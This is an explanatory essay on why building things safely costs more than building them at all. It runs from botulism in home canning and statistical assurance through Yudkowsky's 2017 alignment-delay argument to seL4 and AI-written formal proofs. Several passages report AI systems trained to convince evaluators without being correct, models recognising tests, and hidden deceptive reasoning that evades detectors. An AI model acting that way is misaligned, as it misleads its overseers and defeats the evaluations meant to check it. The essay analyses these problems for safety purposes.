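# Why doing something safely can be much harder than doing it at all, and whether good intentions are enough

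## What the claim says

In many fields, making a technology work without serious harm takes more time, money or skill than making it work at all. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this that if a safe AI system is much harder to build than a dangerous one, a developer who sincerely wants a safe outcome may still fail to achieve it, especially while competitors skip the extra work. Both the point about difficulty and the point about intentions also apply outside computing.

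Home canning shows both points on a small scale. Anyone with a large pot can seal vegetables in jars and boil them, and the jars will usually keep for months and harm nobody. On 19 April 2015, somebody brought potato salad made with home-canned potatoes to a church potluck in Ohio. Of the 77 people who ate at the meal, 29 fell ill with botulism, a paralysing illness caused by a bacterial toxin. Eleven needed mechanical ventilation and one died. The health officials who investigated traced the illness to the salad (McCarty, Angelo and colleagues, 2015, *Large Outbreak of Botulism Associated with a Church Potluck Meal*). The cook had used a boiling-water canner instead of a pressure canner, which is needed to kill the bacterium's spores.

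Water boils at 212°F at sea level, and at that temperature the botulism spores in a low-acid food such as potatoes would take 7 to 11 hours to die, according to Weisskirch (2026) in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right*. Boiling the food that long would turn it to mush. Ten to fifteen pounds of pressure brings the jars to 240–250°F, according to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *ensuring safe home canned food*. Canning these foods safely therefore requires a special pot, an accurate gauge, and a tested processing time for the particular food, jar size and altitude. These extra requirements are the safety cost, which is the time, money or performance someone gives up to make a thing safe rather than only make it work.

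### A weak version and a strong one

"Safety is harder" can mean two things. The weak version is close to logic. Take all the methods of doing a job that a given person knows and can afford. The safe methods are a subset of these, and the cheapest member of a subset can never cost less than the cheapest member of the whole set. If A is the set of available methods, S the safe ones among them, and c(x) the cost of method x, then

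min c(x) over S ≥ min c(x) over A.

The inequality holds only if knowledge and resources stay fixed. A team looking for a safe method may discover one that is cheaper than anything now on sale, but once the discovery is public, a careless rival can use it too and skip any steps that serve only safety. Cost here means the cost of doing the job, excluding accidents. If the cost of accidents is included, the safe method may well be cheaper overall, which is a good reason to choose it but doesn't contradict the inequality.

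The weak version allows for cases where doing something safely is no harder than doing it at all. Jams and pickles contain enough acid to keep the botulism bacterium from growing, so the easy method of canning them in boiling water is already safe, at least as far as botulism goes.

The strong version is that the gap is large, an empirical claim that can be true of potatoes but not of jam. For advanced AI, a 2017 estimate put the extra development time at 50% or more. Researchers have since measured the "alignment tax" on particular models, meaning the extra burden of making an AI system that does what its developers intend, compared with one that does not. How large a gap has to be before it matters depends on what the builder can spare. A household can absorb an extra afternoon of work, but a company three months ahead of its nearest rival will lose its lead if it takes four months longer.

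### Making it safe, knowing it, and keeping it up

Doing something safely can involve three different jobs. The first is making it safe, which for canning potatoes means using the pressure canner correctly. The second is finding out whether it is in fact safe, which is called assurance. The third, where there are competitors, is continuing to pay for the first two while the competitors do not.

Assurance is the easiest to overlook, because a product can be safe without anyone being able to know it. According to CDC's *Home-Canned Foods*, guidance from the US public health agency, nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin that causes botulism. Cooks therefore rely on their record, and Weisskirch reports that they commonly say, "My grandmother did it this way for fifty years and nobody died." National figures can mislead in the same way. The United States had a median of 19 laboratory-confirmed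 cases of foodborne botulism a year between 2001 and 2017, but Weisskirch explains that tested methods keep the number down, so the low number doesn't prove that the danger is slight.

### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a quick way to work out what the grandmother's fifty years are worth, known as the rule of three. Suppose that each jar has the same small chance p of turning poisonous, independently of the others. The chance that n jars in a row are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which so clean a record would come up only 5% of the time:

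(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, though any lower rate remains possible. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, and about three million to rule out one in a million.

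If the grandmother canned twenty jars a year, she made a thousand in her fifty years, and her family can conclude only that fewer than about three jars in a thousand go bad. In a county that cans 100,000 jars a year by her method, up to about 300 could still be poisonous. This is also why showing that something is safe can take more work than making it safe. One good idea may make a product ten times safer, but showing that by trials alone takes ten times as many trials.

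*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or about twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars do kill people, at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

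In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, a safety researcher objected that this reasoning is unrealistic because nobody develops a car without abundant precautions. The researcher argued that the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers could justify beforehand. The objection is fair, but it moves part of the work of assurance from the road to the design stage rather than removing it. It helps most where engineers understand what they have built.

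The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that someone notices the failures. Real testing often breaks these assumptions. A thousand jars from one kitchen, with one canner and one garden's soil, are weaker evidence than a thousand jars from a thousand kitchens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such reviews, says that a reviewer who reads that a drug trial found no side effects should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Canning failures can also go uncounted, because people throw away jars that smell odd, or they fall ill and never connect the illness with a jar.

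### Training and alignment

AI strains all of these assumptions because of how developers build the models. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network an immense quantity of text and other data. The network predicts, for example, the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of the work they want, then reward outputs that people like and penalise those they do not. Nobody programs the model's behaviour by hand, and researchers often cannot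 trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. This is difficult because training can reward only what someone can measure, which only partly matches what the developers intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this fault.

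Even where the tests resemble real use, there are too few of them. Developers check their models with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can or will do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. By the rule of three, a thousand answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly three in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, that would be close to three million failures.

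Jones and colleagues also got more information from each test by estimating how probable a harmful answer was for each query, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one appeared. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Assurance may therefore take fewer tests than the rule of three suggests. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and a developer serving the public cannot be sure of that.

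Capable AI systems are harder to test for safety because they may be able to tell when they are being tested. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that it is hard to distinguish such a system behaving well from it appearing to behave well. The essay's nearest parallel from older engineering is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the engines gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. An outsider can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but nobody can responsibly run the matching test on a powerful AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real chance to escape human control and watching what it did.

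Karnofsky was writing mainly about future systems. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests, though they caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. They also note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI. The mailing-list objection is much weaker here, because a car maker can combine road testing with a detailed understanding of brakes and steering, while AI developers understand their systems far less well.

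### What good intentions may lack

Unlike the Ohio cook, companies have competitors. Bengio and colleagues write that a firm that delays a release for more testing usually risks losing customers to a less careful one. Governments that regard AI as strategically important face a similar choice. The pressure is worse when it is expensive to show that a product is safe. For example, two market stalls might sell canned beans, one run by a seller who pressure-cans them and the other by a seller who only boils them. The jars look alike, so the careful seller has higher costs but no visible difference to show customers. Buyers would reward care if they could see it, which is one reason inspection and labelling can change how a market works.

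To have good intentions is to want the safe outcome sincerely. That is compatible with lacking at least four other things:

- knowledge of the danger, which the Ohio cook presumably did not have;
- skill, since even the owner of a pressure canner has to vent it, check its gauge and adjust for altitude;
- means, such as the price of the equipment or the hours to use it properly;
- freedom from competition, so that taking the extra time does not hand the business to somebody who won't.

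Psychologists who study behaviour have a similar model called COM-B. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes it as saying that a person, group or organisation acts in a certain way only if they have the capability and opportunity to do so, and are more motivated to do that than the alternatives. Knowledge and skill belong under capability, while means and freedom from competition fit roughly under opportunity. COM-B is a framework for organising evidence and proves nothing about any particular case. Its condition about motivation is still useful here, because a developer can sincerely want safety but want to be first even more.

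Good intentions still have value. Weisskirch observes that many people who can food unsafely learned the method from someone they trusted and sincerely care about the people they share the jars with. They have good reason to change once they learn about the spores, while someone indifferent to the guests might not. A leaflet can supply the missing knowledge, a class can teach the skill, and a borrowed canner can provide the equipment. Freedom from competition is harder to provide, because it depends on what rivals do or on a rule that also applies to them.

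## The 2017 argument that safe AI takes at least half as long again

If careful developers have careless rivals, it matters how much extra time the care takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated this in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, dated 22 February 2017. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of subjects as people can. Yudkowsky was writing for readers who accepted that a powerful AI might have bad goals but doubted that preventing this would take much longer.

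The proposition compares two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing power. The responsible one hurries where it can, takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, and ends with an aligned advanced AI. The other takes every possible shortcut and ends with an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky claimed that in the ordinary case the responsible project will need at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time, which a project cannot always shorten by hiring more people.

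If the careless project takes T years, the claim is that

responsible project's time ≥ T + min(T/2, 2).

The two limits, 50% longer and two years longer, are equal when the careless project takes four years. If the careless project takes one year, the responsible one needs at least eighteen months. If it takes ten years, the responsible one needs at least twelve, which is only 20% longer. "Half as long again" is accurate for careless projects of up to four years but overstates the minimum for longer ones.

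The claim concerns the ordinary case, so one lucky project would not refute it. The estimated delay also assumes only a low standard of success, since a project that barely meets the 25% threshold fails nearly three times in four. A team that wanted a 95% chance would presumably need longer still. Yudkowsky later described an even lower standard in *AGI Ruin*, where any outcome with human survivors counts as having solved alignment.

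### Intelligence and goals

Yudkowsky assumed the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be very skilled at all this and use the skill only to count grains of sand.

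Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still not see that counting sand is pointless. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, the machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty grasps them. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that a machine that wants paperclips would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips it led to, and so would refuse to stop wanting them. The weak form of the thesis is only that such a machine is possible, while the strong form adds that it needs no special twist or defect and is no harder to design than its goal is to pursue. Yudkowsky concludes that people can build a benevolent AI, but that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be benevolent anyway.

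If intelligence did bring good goals with it, the careful project would have little to add, and the two projects might finish together. The orthogonality thesis therefore matters to the argument, but it gives no reason to expect a delay of 50% rather than 5%. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the name for obscuring this, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would imply that aligned AI is extremely unlikely. The basic thesis is only that unaligned AI is possible, and developers do not choose goals at random.

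Yudkowsky also assumed that alignment is not trivial. Bostrom gives some support for this, writing that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky drew on engineering to estimate the size of the delay.

### Rockets, surgeons and operating systems

To the best of Yudkowsky's knowledge, development usually takes at least 50% longer when a project makes a strong demand, rather than a minimal one, for any one of these:

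- safety of any kind;
- reliable behaviour in new, one-time conditions that nobody can test beforehand;
- reliable behaviour under strong forces;
- avoidance of a single catastrophic failure;
- resistance to strong optimisation, a search powerful enough to push a system into states its designers never pictured;
- agreement with a user's complicated wishes.

Yudkowsky's examples include space probes, which need extraordinary checking because nobody can correct them after launch. Surgery on people probably takes at least 50% longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would if killing one plant in ten were acceptable. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep their code small and approve every element of it. Yudkowsky guesses that this adds far more than 50% to the time each function takes, compared with larger Linux projects. An advanced AI would face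 most of these difficulties at once.

These comparisons come from memory and general knowledge, and all are from fields where failure is expensive. Looking at jam-making would have led to a different answer, and some engineers would say that jet airliners became safe through ordinary engineering. A fair sample would need pairs of projects that built the same thing with and without care, and such pairs are rare. In the most striking example, NASA paid a hundred times the usual cost per line for nearly bug-free code. Part of that money may have paid for people working at the same time, so the figure doesn't translate directly into serial time. The same caution applies to software that engineers have proved correct.

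Some of the comparisons also fail to separate safety from working at all. Yudkowsky says that most of the cost of a rocket goes on keeping it from exploding. But a rocket that explodes can't put a satellite into orbit, so most of that money is the cost of a working rocket rather than an added cost of safety. OpenBSD and amateur encryption are better comparisons. A less secure operating system can serve its users well for years, and amateur encryption seems to work until a competent attacker tries to break it.

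AI has something of both. A chatbot that ignored its users' instructions would have few customers, so even a careless company has to do some alignment work to have a product, and that work does not count towards the gap. But an AI system can appear to work and then fail in new conditions, as the coin-collecting agent did when researchers moved the coin. In the proposition, the careless project produces something its builders would not want if they understood it. The argument requires only that they believe it will be useful and finish it first.

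Yudkowsky also appeals to the history of AI, in which researchers once assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. If AI problems are usually harder than they look, alignment probably is too. But making AI capable is also an AI problem, and if both jobs take longer than expected, the ratio of development times for safe and unsafe AI need not change. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently general AI might solve problems like vision along the way, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it would not align itself.

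### The extra work, task by task

Yudkowsky also supports the claim by listing what a careful team would have to do. He starts from the observation that engineers who don't fully understand a structure have to build it far stronger than it needs to be. Some Roman bridges are still standing after two thousand years, which is probably much longer than their builders required. If engineers had known that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, would be the part to fail, they could have put all their extra effort there. An AI team that can't predict which part will fail has to take precautions everywhere.

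In the Arbital article, a careful team limits how far the system may improve itself, so its programmers do by hand some work that the careless project leaves to the system. They build monitoring tools, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. They don't rent computers from Amazon, to keep the code private and the system away from the internet. People approve every major step, which slows everything to human speed. Before the system acts, the team queries it at length about the predicted outcome. When something odd occurs, they stop and find the cause instead of trying patches until the program runs again. Yudkowsky also expected at least one important safety idea to need 500% more work or a solution to a deep research problem.

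The list is partly out of date. It assumes that programmers assemble an AI from separate parts and can keep large neural networks out of the parts they have to trust. In current models, the neural network performs nearly all the functions, so programmers can hardly take that precaution, and inspection is harder.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list written in July 2017, fits current models better because it assumes heavy use of neural networks. It describes what might force an imaginary company, DeepAI, to stop and rebuild when it could have a self-improving system within a year if it were reckless. Its engineers may want an alarm that goes off when the system reasons about certain subjects, and find that this reasoning is scattered across the system in a form no program can recognise. They may forbid the system to think about deceiving people, and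 find that it can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. They may also be tempted to remove each symptom their detectors find. Eventually the detectors would find nothing, even though the underlying fault was still there.

The introduction to *Brainstorm* describes the list as narrow, the product of one person on one day, and suggests that the real trouble would come earlier. For example, a team might see signs of hostile reasoning in a mass of numbers but not know how to change it. These scenarios are informed speculation, which makes a delay plausible but doesn't measure it. The most useful point is that finding a fault may take much less time than fixing it.

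### The founder who means well

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 2017, considers good intentions through the example of a drone company. Amber has invested in the company, which has raised $100 million to build drones that would buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, hopes to make money and help those countries. When Amber asks what would happen if somebody tricked the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a prototype and a small pilot market.

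Coral, a computer security professional, considers the project hopeless because Topaz imagines only how the drones will work, never how they might fail. MIRI's preceding dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, distinguishes two skills he lacks. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief who wants the password file, and so encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with a security mindset, a term Coral takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, worries about relying on the file staying secret at all, and so has the computer store only a "hash" of each password. A hash is a scrambled version that is extremely hard to turn back into the original, so a thief who reads the file still has no password to type in.

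Amber suggests that the investors appoint a special adviser on robustness. Coral says this would fail for two reasons. First, an adviser has limited influence and would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure with a founder who is afraid of reaching the market second. Coral thinks the person with the skill needs to be at least a co-founder whom the others trust. Second, Topaz and his investors couldn't tell who was a real security expert, just as the investor Paul Graham observed that a chief executive without taste in design cannot tell a good designer from a confident impostor. They might well pick someone who showed a slide of forbidden passwords and talked gravely about safety.

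Topaz has money, one of the four things that good intentions may lack. But he lacks the skill, and he can't reliably hire people who have it because he can't recognise it in them. The Ohio cook could have learned from a leaflet, since experts had already worked out how to can potatoes safely, but nobody has written such a leaflet for a new kind of system.

Topaz is a character written to fail. Critics of the dialogue pointed to PayPal, whose founders did not foresee how much fraud they would face but succeeded largely because they learned to fight it. Graham himself advised start-ups in 2005 to ignore heavy-duty security at first. But PayPal could lose some money, learn from the losses and carry on. Coral agrees that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that cannot destroy anything important, so the disagreement is partly about which products can survive their first failure.

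The dialogues' claims about who can learn the security mindset are also more tentative than they sound. In the earlier MIRI dialogue, Coral says that talent benefits greatly from training but that some people seem unable to think this way. Schneier, whom the dialogue quotes, has only speculated about how much of the mindset is innate, though he thinks technical knowledge is far easier to teach. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 security professionals who strongly identified as having it. They found three connected aspects: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether the flaws matter. These develop in different ways, which suggests that the mindset is not a single fixed trait. But a study of people who say they have the skill cannot show who is unable to acquire it. Even if Topaz could learn it, he will fail if he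 sees no reason to.

### Stripping a careful method

Amber asks whether good security practice might make a team tidy enough to reach the market first. Coral answers that if everyone has the same tools and knowledge, a rival can always copy an unusually fast careful method, leave out the steps that serve only safety, and finish even sooner. This is again the weak version of the claim about safety. If the careful method takes C months and those steps take s of them, the rival's version takes C − s months.

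The reasoning shows which project is slower but not by how much. If s were one day, the difference would hardly matter. Many safety steps also serve a second purpose. A colleague who reviews code for security holes will notice ordinary bugs too, and a rival who skips the review may lose more time to crashes than the review would have taken. The fastest careless project would then keep the review, and the gap would shrink.

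Better design can shrink the extra time further. Coral says engineers have to robustly build every part an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, runs programs in separate compartments, so its designers can concentrate on the layer that keeps the compartments apart. A careless rival could still save work by skipping the compartments, but it would save less. Developers also hope to hand much of the alignment work to AI systems, which could shorten the careful project considerably. But the same systems could also speed up the careless project, which would not have to check their work as thoroughly.

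### Why a fivefold improvement may change nothing

Amber pleads that raising the drones' chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be well worth the effort. Coral replies that help of this kind multiplies the odds and does not add percentage points. Suppose the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against success, and tactful advice makes them five times better. They are then 200,000 to 1 against. The chance of success has risen from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%, a gain of four in a million. The same fivefold improvement is worth far more to a project that already has a reasonable chance:

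| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 to 1 against | 200,000 to 1 against | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 5.7 to 1 against | 1.1 to 1 against | 47% |
| 50% | even | 5 to 1 in favour | 83% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 in favour | 495 to 1 in favour | 99.8% |

On a graph of p, the chance of success, against x, the logarithm of the odds, these points lie on a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A project that starts with odds of a million to one against needs nine fivefold improvements before it is more likely to succeed than to fail.

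The arithmetic is sound, but the starting figure is invented and implies great confidence, though Coral has never met Topaz. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged him and that his project really has a 15% chance. His overall chance is then at least 0.15%, about 1,500 times the original figure. A fivefold improvement in the odds would now add about three chances in a thousand, which might be worth a polite conversation if many people's livelihoods depended on the project. Help can also improve the odds by much more than fivefold, as one sheet of instructions could have done for the Ohio cook.

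In a November 2017 document on what a good AGI project would need, Yudkowsky judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were both still in the "basement" of the curve in understanding how hard alignment is. This was a personal judgement, and it is now nine years old.

### When the careful team is ahead

In the proposition, both projects have the same knowledge and similar computing power. A real careful team might have more of both, and it will finish first if its lead is longer than the delay. If the careless project takes two years, the delay is one year or more by the formula. If the careless project took only six months, the minimum delay would be three months, and a fairly short lead might be enough.

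Yudkowsky called for a lead of at least one year, and preferably two. He warned that for a year or more, the team would have a system that it could not yet align well enough to use, but that anyone could make catastrophically dangerous by removing its safety features and running it at full power. If the code leaked during that time, the team would lose its lead. A rival who learned only the key ideas might build an unaligned system with a tenth of the labour. Good intentions don't prevent theft, so the careful team needs excellent security and trustworthy leaders as well as a head start.

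In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for a treaty of unlimited duration against building superintelligence. Bostrom objects that a sound policy must also weigh the technology's benefits, since people will keep dying if nobody builds it. His objection concerns how much delay is worth accepting and doesn't affect the 2017 estimate of how much longer safe AI would take.

Some researchers doubt that alignment will be so hard. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, has said that if the job is only to train away faults that are easy to detect, developers are quite capable of it. But Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article that even if alignment is simple in principle, putting it into a real system could still make development take half as long again. He cites an experiment in which students' average-case forecasts were indistinguishable from their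 best-case forecasts, and the results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

People can also miss an easy precaution because nobody has needed it before. Steam pumps had never required brakes, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without them in 1769. He reportedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could learn from the crash, but the developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. Even a team that knew what to do could run out of time if a rival were close behind.

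## Software proved correct: what near-certainty costs

Few engineering teams record the work of making something function separately from the work of making it safe, so Yudkowsky had to estimate the difference from general knowledge. The team that built the seL4 microkernel at NICTA, an Australian research institute, did keep separate records. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much labour went into writing the software and how much went into proving it correct.

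seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted control of the hardware. It decides which program runs next and what memory each one may use. A kernel can contain the damage when an ordinary program goes wrong, but nothing contains a fault in the kernel itself. The designers of seL4 therefore moved everything they could out of this privileged position, even the drivers that operate attached devices, which makes it a "microkernel". Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counted 8,700 remaining lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write for one type of processor.

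### What the proof establishes

A test shows what a program does with one input. A proof of correctness covers every input at once, so it escapes the rule of three, which limits what any number of clean trials can show. The seL4 team began with a detailed design, which they wrote as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell. They then added a specification, a precise description of what each kernel operation must do, and later rewrote the design in C. The proof links the three:

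behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification.

If the specification never allows one program to overwrite another's memory without permission, for example, the C code can't do so either.

People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked that each step followed from the ones before. Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every task waiting for the processor is ready to run. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. Adding the one about waiting tasks, along with the kernel change that required it, took nine person-months.

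If certain assumptions hold, seL4 cannot crash or enter an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. In the 2014 version, the hardware had to work as its makers described. The team also assumed, without proof, that the assembly code, the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. A separate proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets did not cover leaks through those caches. Klein and colleagues add that no theorem will help "if processor and memory are melting underneath". Programs running on a correct kernel can also still contain errors.

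### Ten times the work, or twice

Designing and coding the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, including only two person-months for the C code. Proving it correct took 20.5 person-years, about nine times as much, but nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need about eight person-years for the kernel and proof together. For comparison, they noted that a standard formula estimates four person-years to build seL4 without a proof, and that an experienced German team spent about six building Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof.

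| What is compared | Person-years with proof | Person-years without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the labour on seL4 | 22.7 | 2.2 | 10.3 |
| The same, without the reusable tools | 13.7 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Forecast for a new kernel, against seL4's own coding | 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| The same forecast, against the cost formula | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| The same forecast, against Pistachio | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 3.6 seems a fairer guide to a second project than the factor of two that Klein and colleagues emphasise, because both figures behind it assume programmers as efficient as theirs. Both ratios use the estimate of eight person-years, which is a forecast by people who wanted others to adopt their method.

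The 2017 claim was about calendar time, which the team could have shortened only so far by adding people. They designed and proved the kernel between April 2005 and July 2009. Two people could do 2.2 person-years of work in about thirteen months, so the proof may have added three years. Yudkowsky's formula would have required a delay of only about half a year. But he assumed that a 25% chance of success was enough, while the seL4 team wanted near-certainty and had to invent much of the method as they went.

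Proof could be the cheapest option for customers who must have very high assurance anyway. The labour on seL4 and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. According to Klein and colleagues, the industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for software certified to the second-highest level of a widely used security standard, and that level requires less assurance than their proof provides.

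Yudkowsky's most striking example is the NASA code that cost a hundred times the usual price per line. At the same rate for labour, the cost formula's four person-years come to about $64 per line for seL4 without a proof. A hundred times that would be $6,400, nearly eighteen times what seL4 cost with its proof. The NASA figure could still be right, since spacecraft software may need testing and documentation that a research kernel does not. But it is weak evidence about what near-certainty has to cost, because Yudkowsky gave no breakdown and the seL4 figures show how much such a multiple depends on what one counts as the usual price.

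### Finding faults, and showing there are none

Only part of the proof effort made the kernel safer; the rest went into showing that it was safe. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but plenty of them could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

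The later proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets took 3.4 person-years, about one and a half times the labour of designing and writing the kernel. It led to a new way of scheduling programs and one minor change to the code. Klein and colleagues write that, apart from those changes, the proof left seL4 no more secure than before. It gave users evidence of the kernel's security and an exact account of how to configure the system so that the theorem applies.

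A proof also has to be updated as the software changes. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. One change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. However, the team no longer had to fix bugs in the code it had verified, and bug fixing is a large part of ordinary maintenance.

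The verified kernel was also slower, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, compared with 188 for the team's fastest unverified version. In the worst case, an urgent signal from a device might wait about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because changes to shorten the wait would have been hard to prove correct.

Each new type of processor requires more proof work. Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the seL4 proofs, finished the proof of correctness for 64-bit ARM processors in 2024. In 2025 it proved that programs cannot alter data without permission, and in August 2026 that they cannot read it without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and the Australian government had funded NICTA. The people who proved seL4 correct had the skill and the means, and they did not have to beat a rival to market.

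### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 team hoped that automation would remove the remaining difference in cost. Their blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) set the goal of verified software that costs no more than ordinary code. Ten years later, AI systems can write the proofs that verification requires.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. The researchers started from existing "fuzz tests", in which a small program feeds a library enormous numbers of generated inputs while testers watch for crashes. According to a Russian technology report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает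 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test one by one.

The project covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorem for each program is that it ends normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error. A memory error is a read or write outside the memory set aside for the program, which attackers can often exploit. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million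 lines in total, some 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, which people wrote by hand.

These theorems guarantee much less than the seL4 theorem. A library that unpacked every file into the wrong contents would still satisfy them if it didn't crash. They apply only to the parts of a library that the tests run, and they don't cover programs that do several things at once, code loaded while a program is running, or hardware that malfunctions.

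The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is considerably harder to model but far more widely used. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published the first proof covering a complete x86 Linux program on 30 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

Other AI proofs do cover what a program is supposed to achieve. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One of these, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure".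 An agent guided by people drafted the specifications.

### Who writes the specification?

An AI system can write proofs unsupervised because a mistake in one does no harm. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the AI tries again. But the checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one that users need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in experts still being needed. But Klein and colleagues had conceded much the same point in 2014, that a proved program may still contain every bug in its specification.

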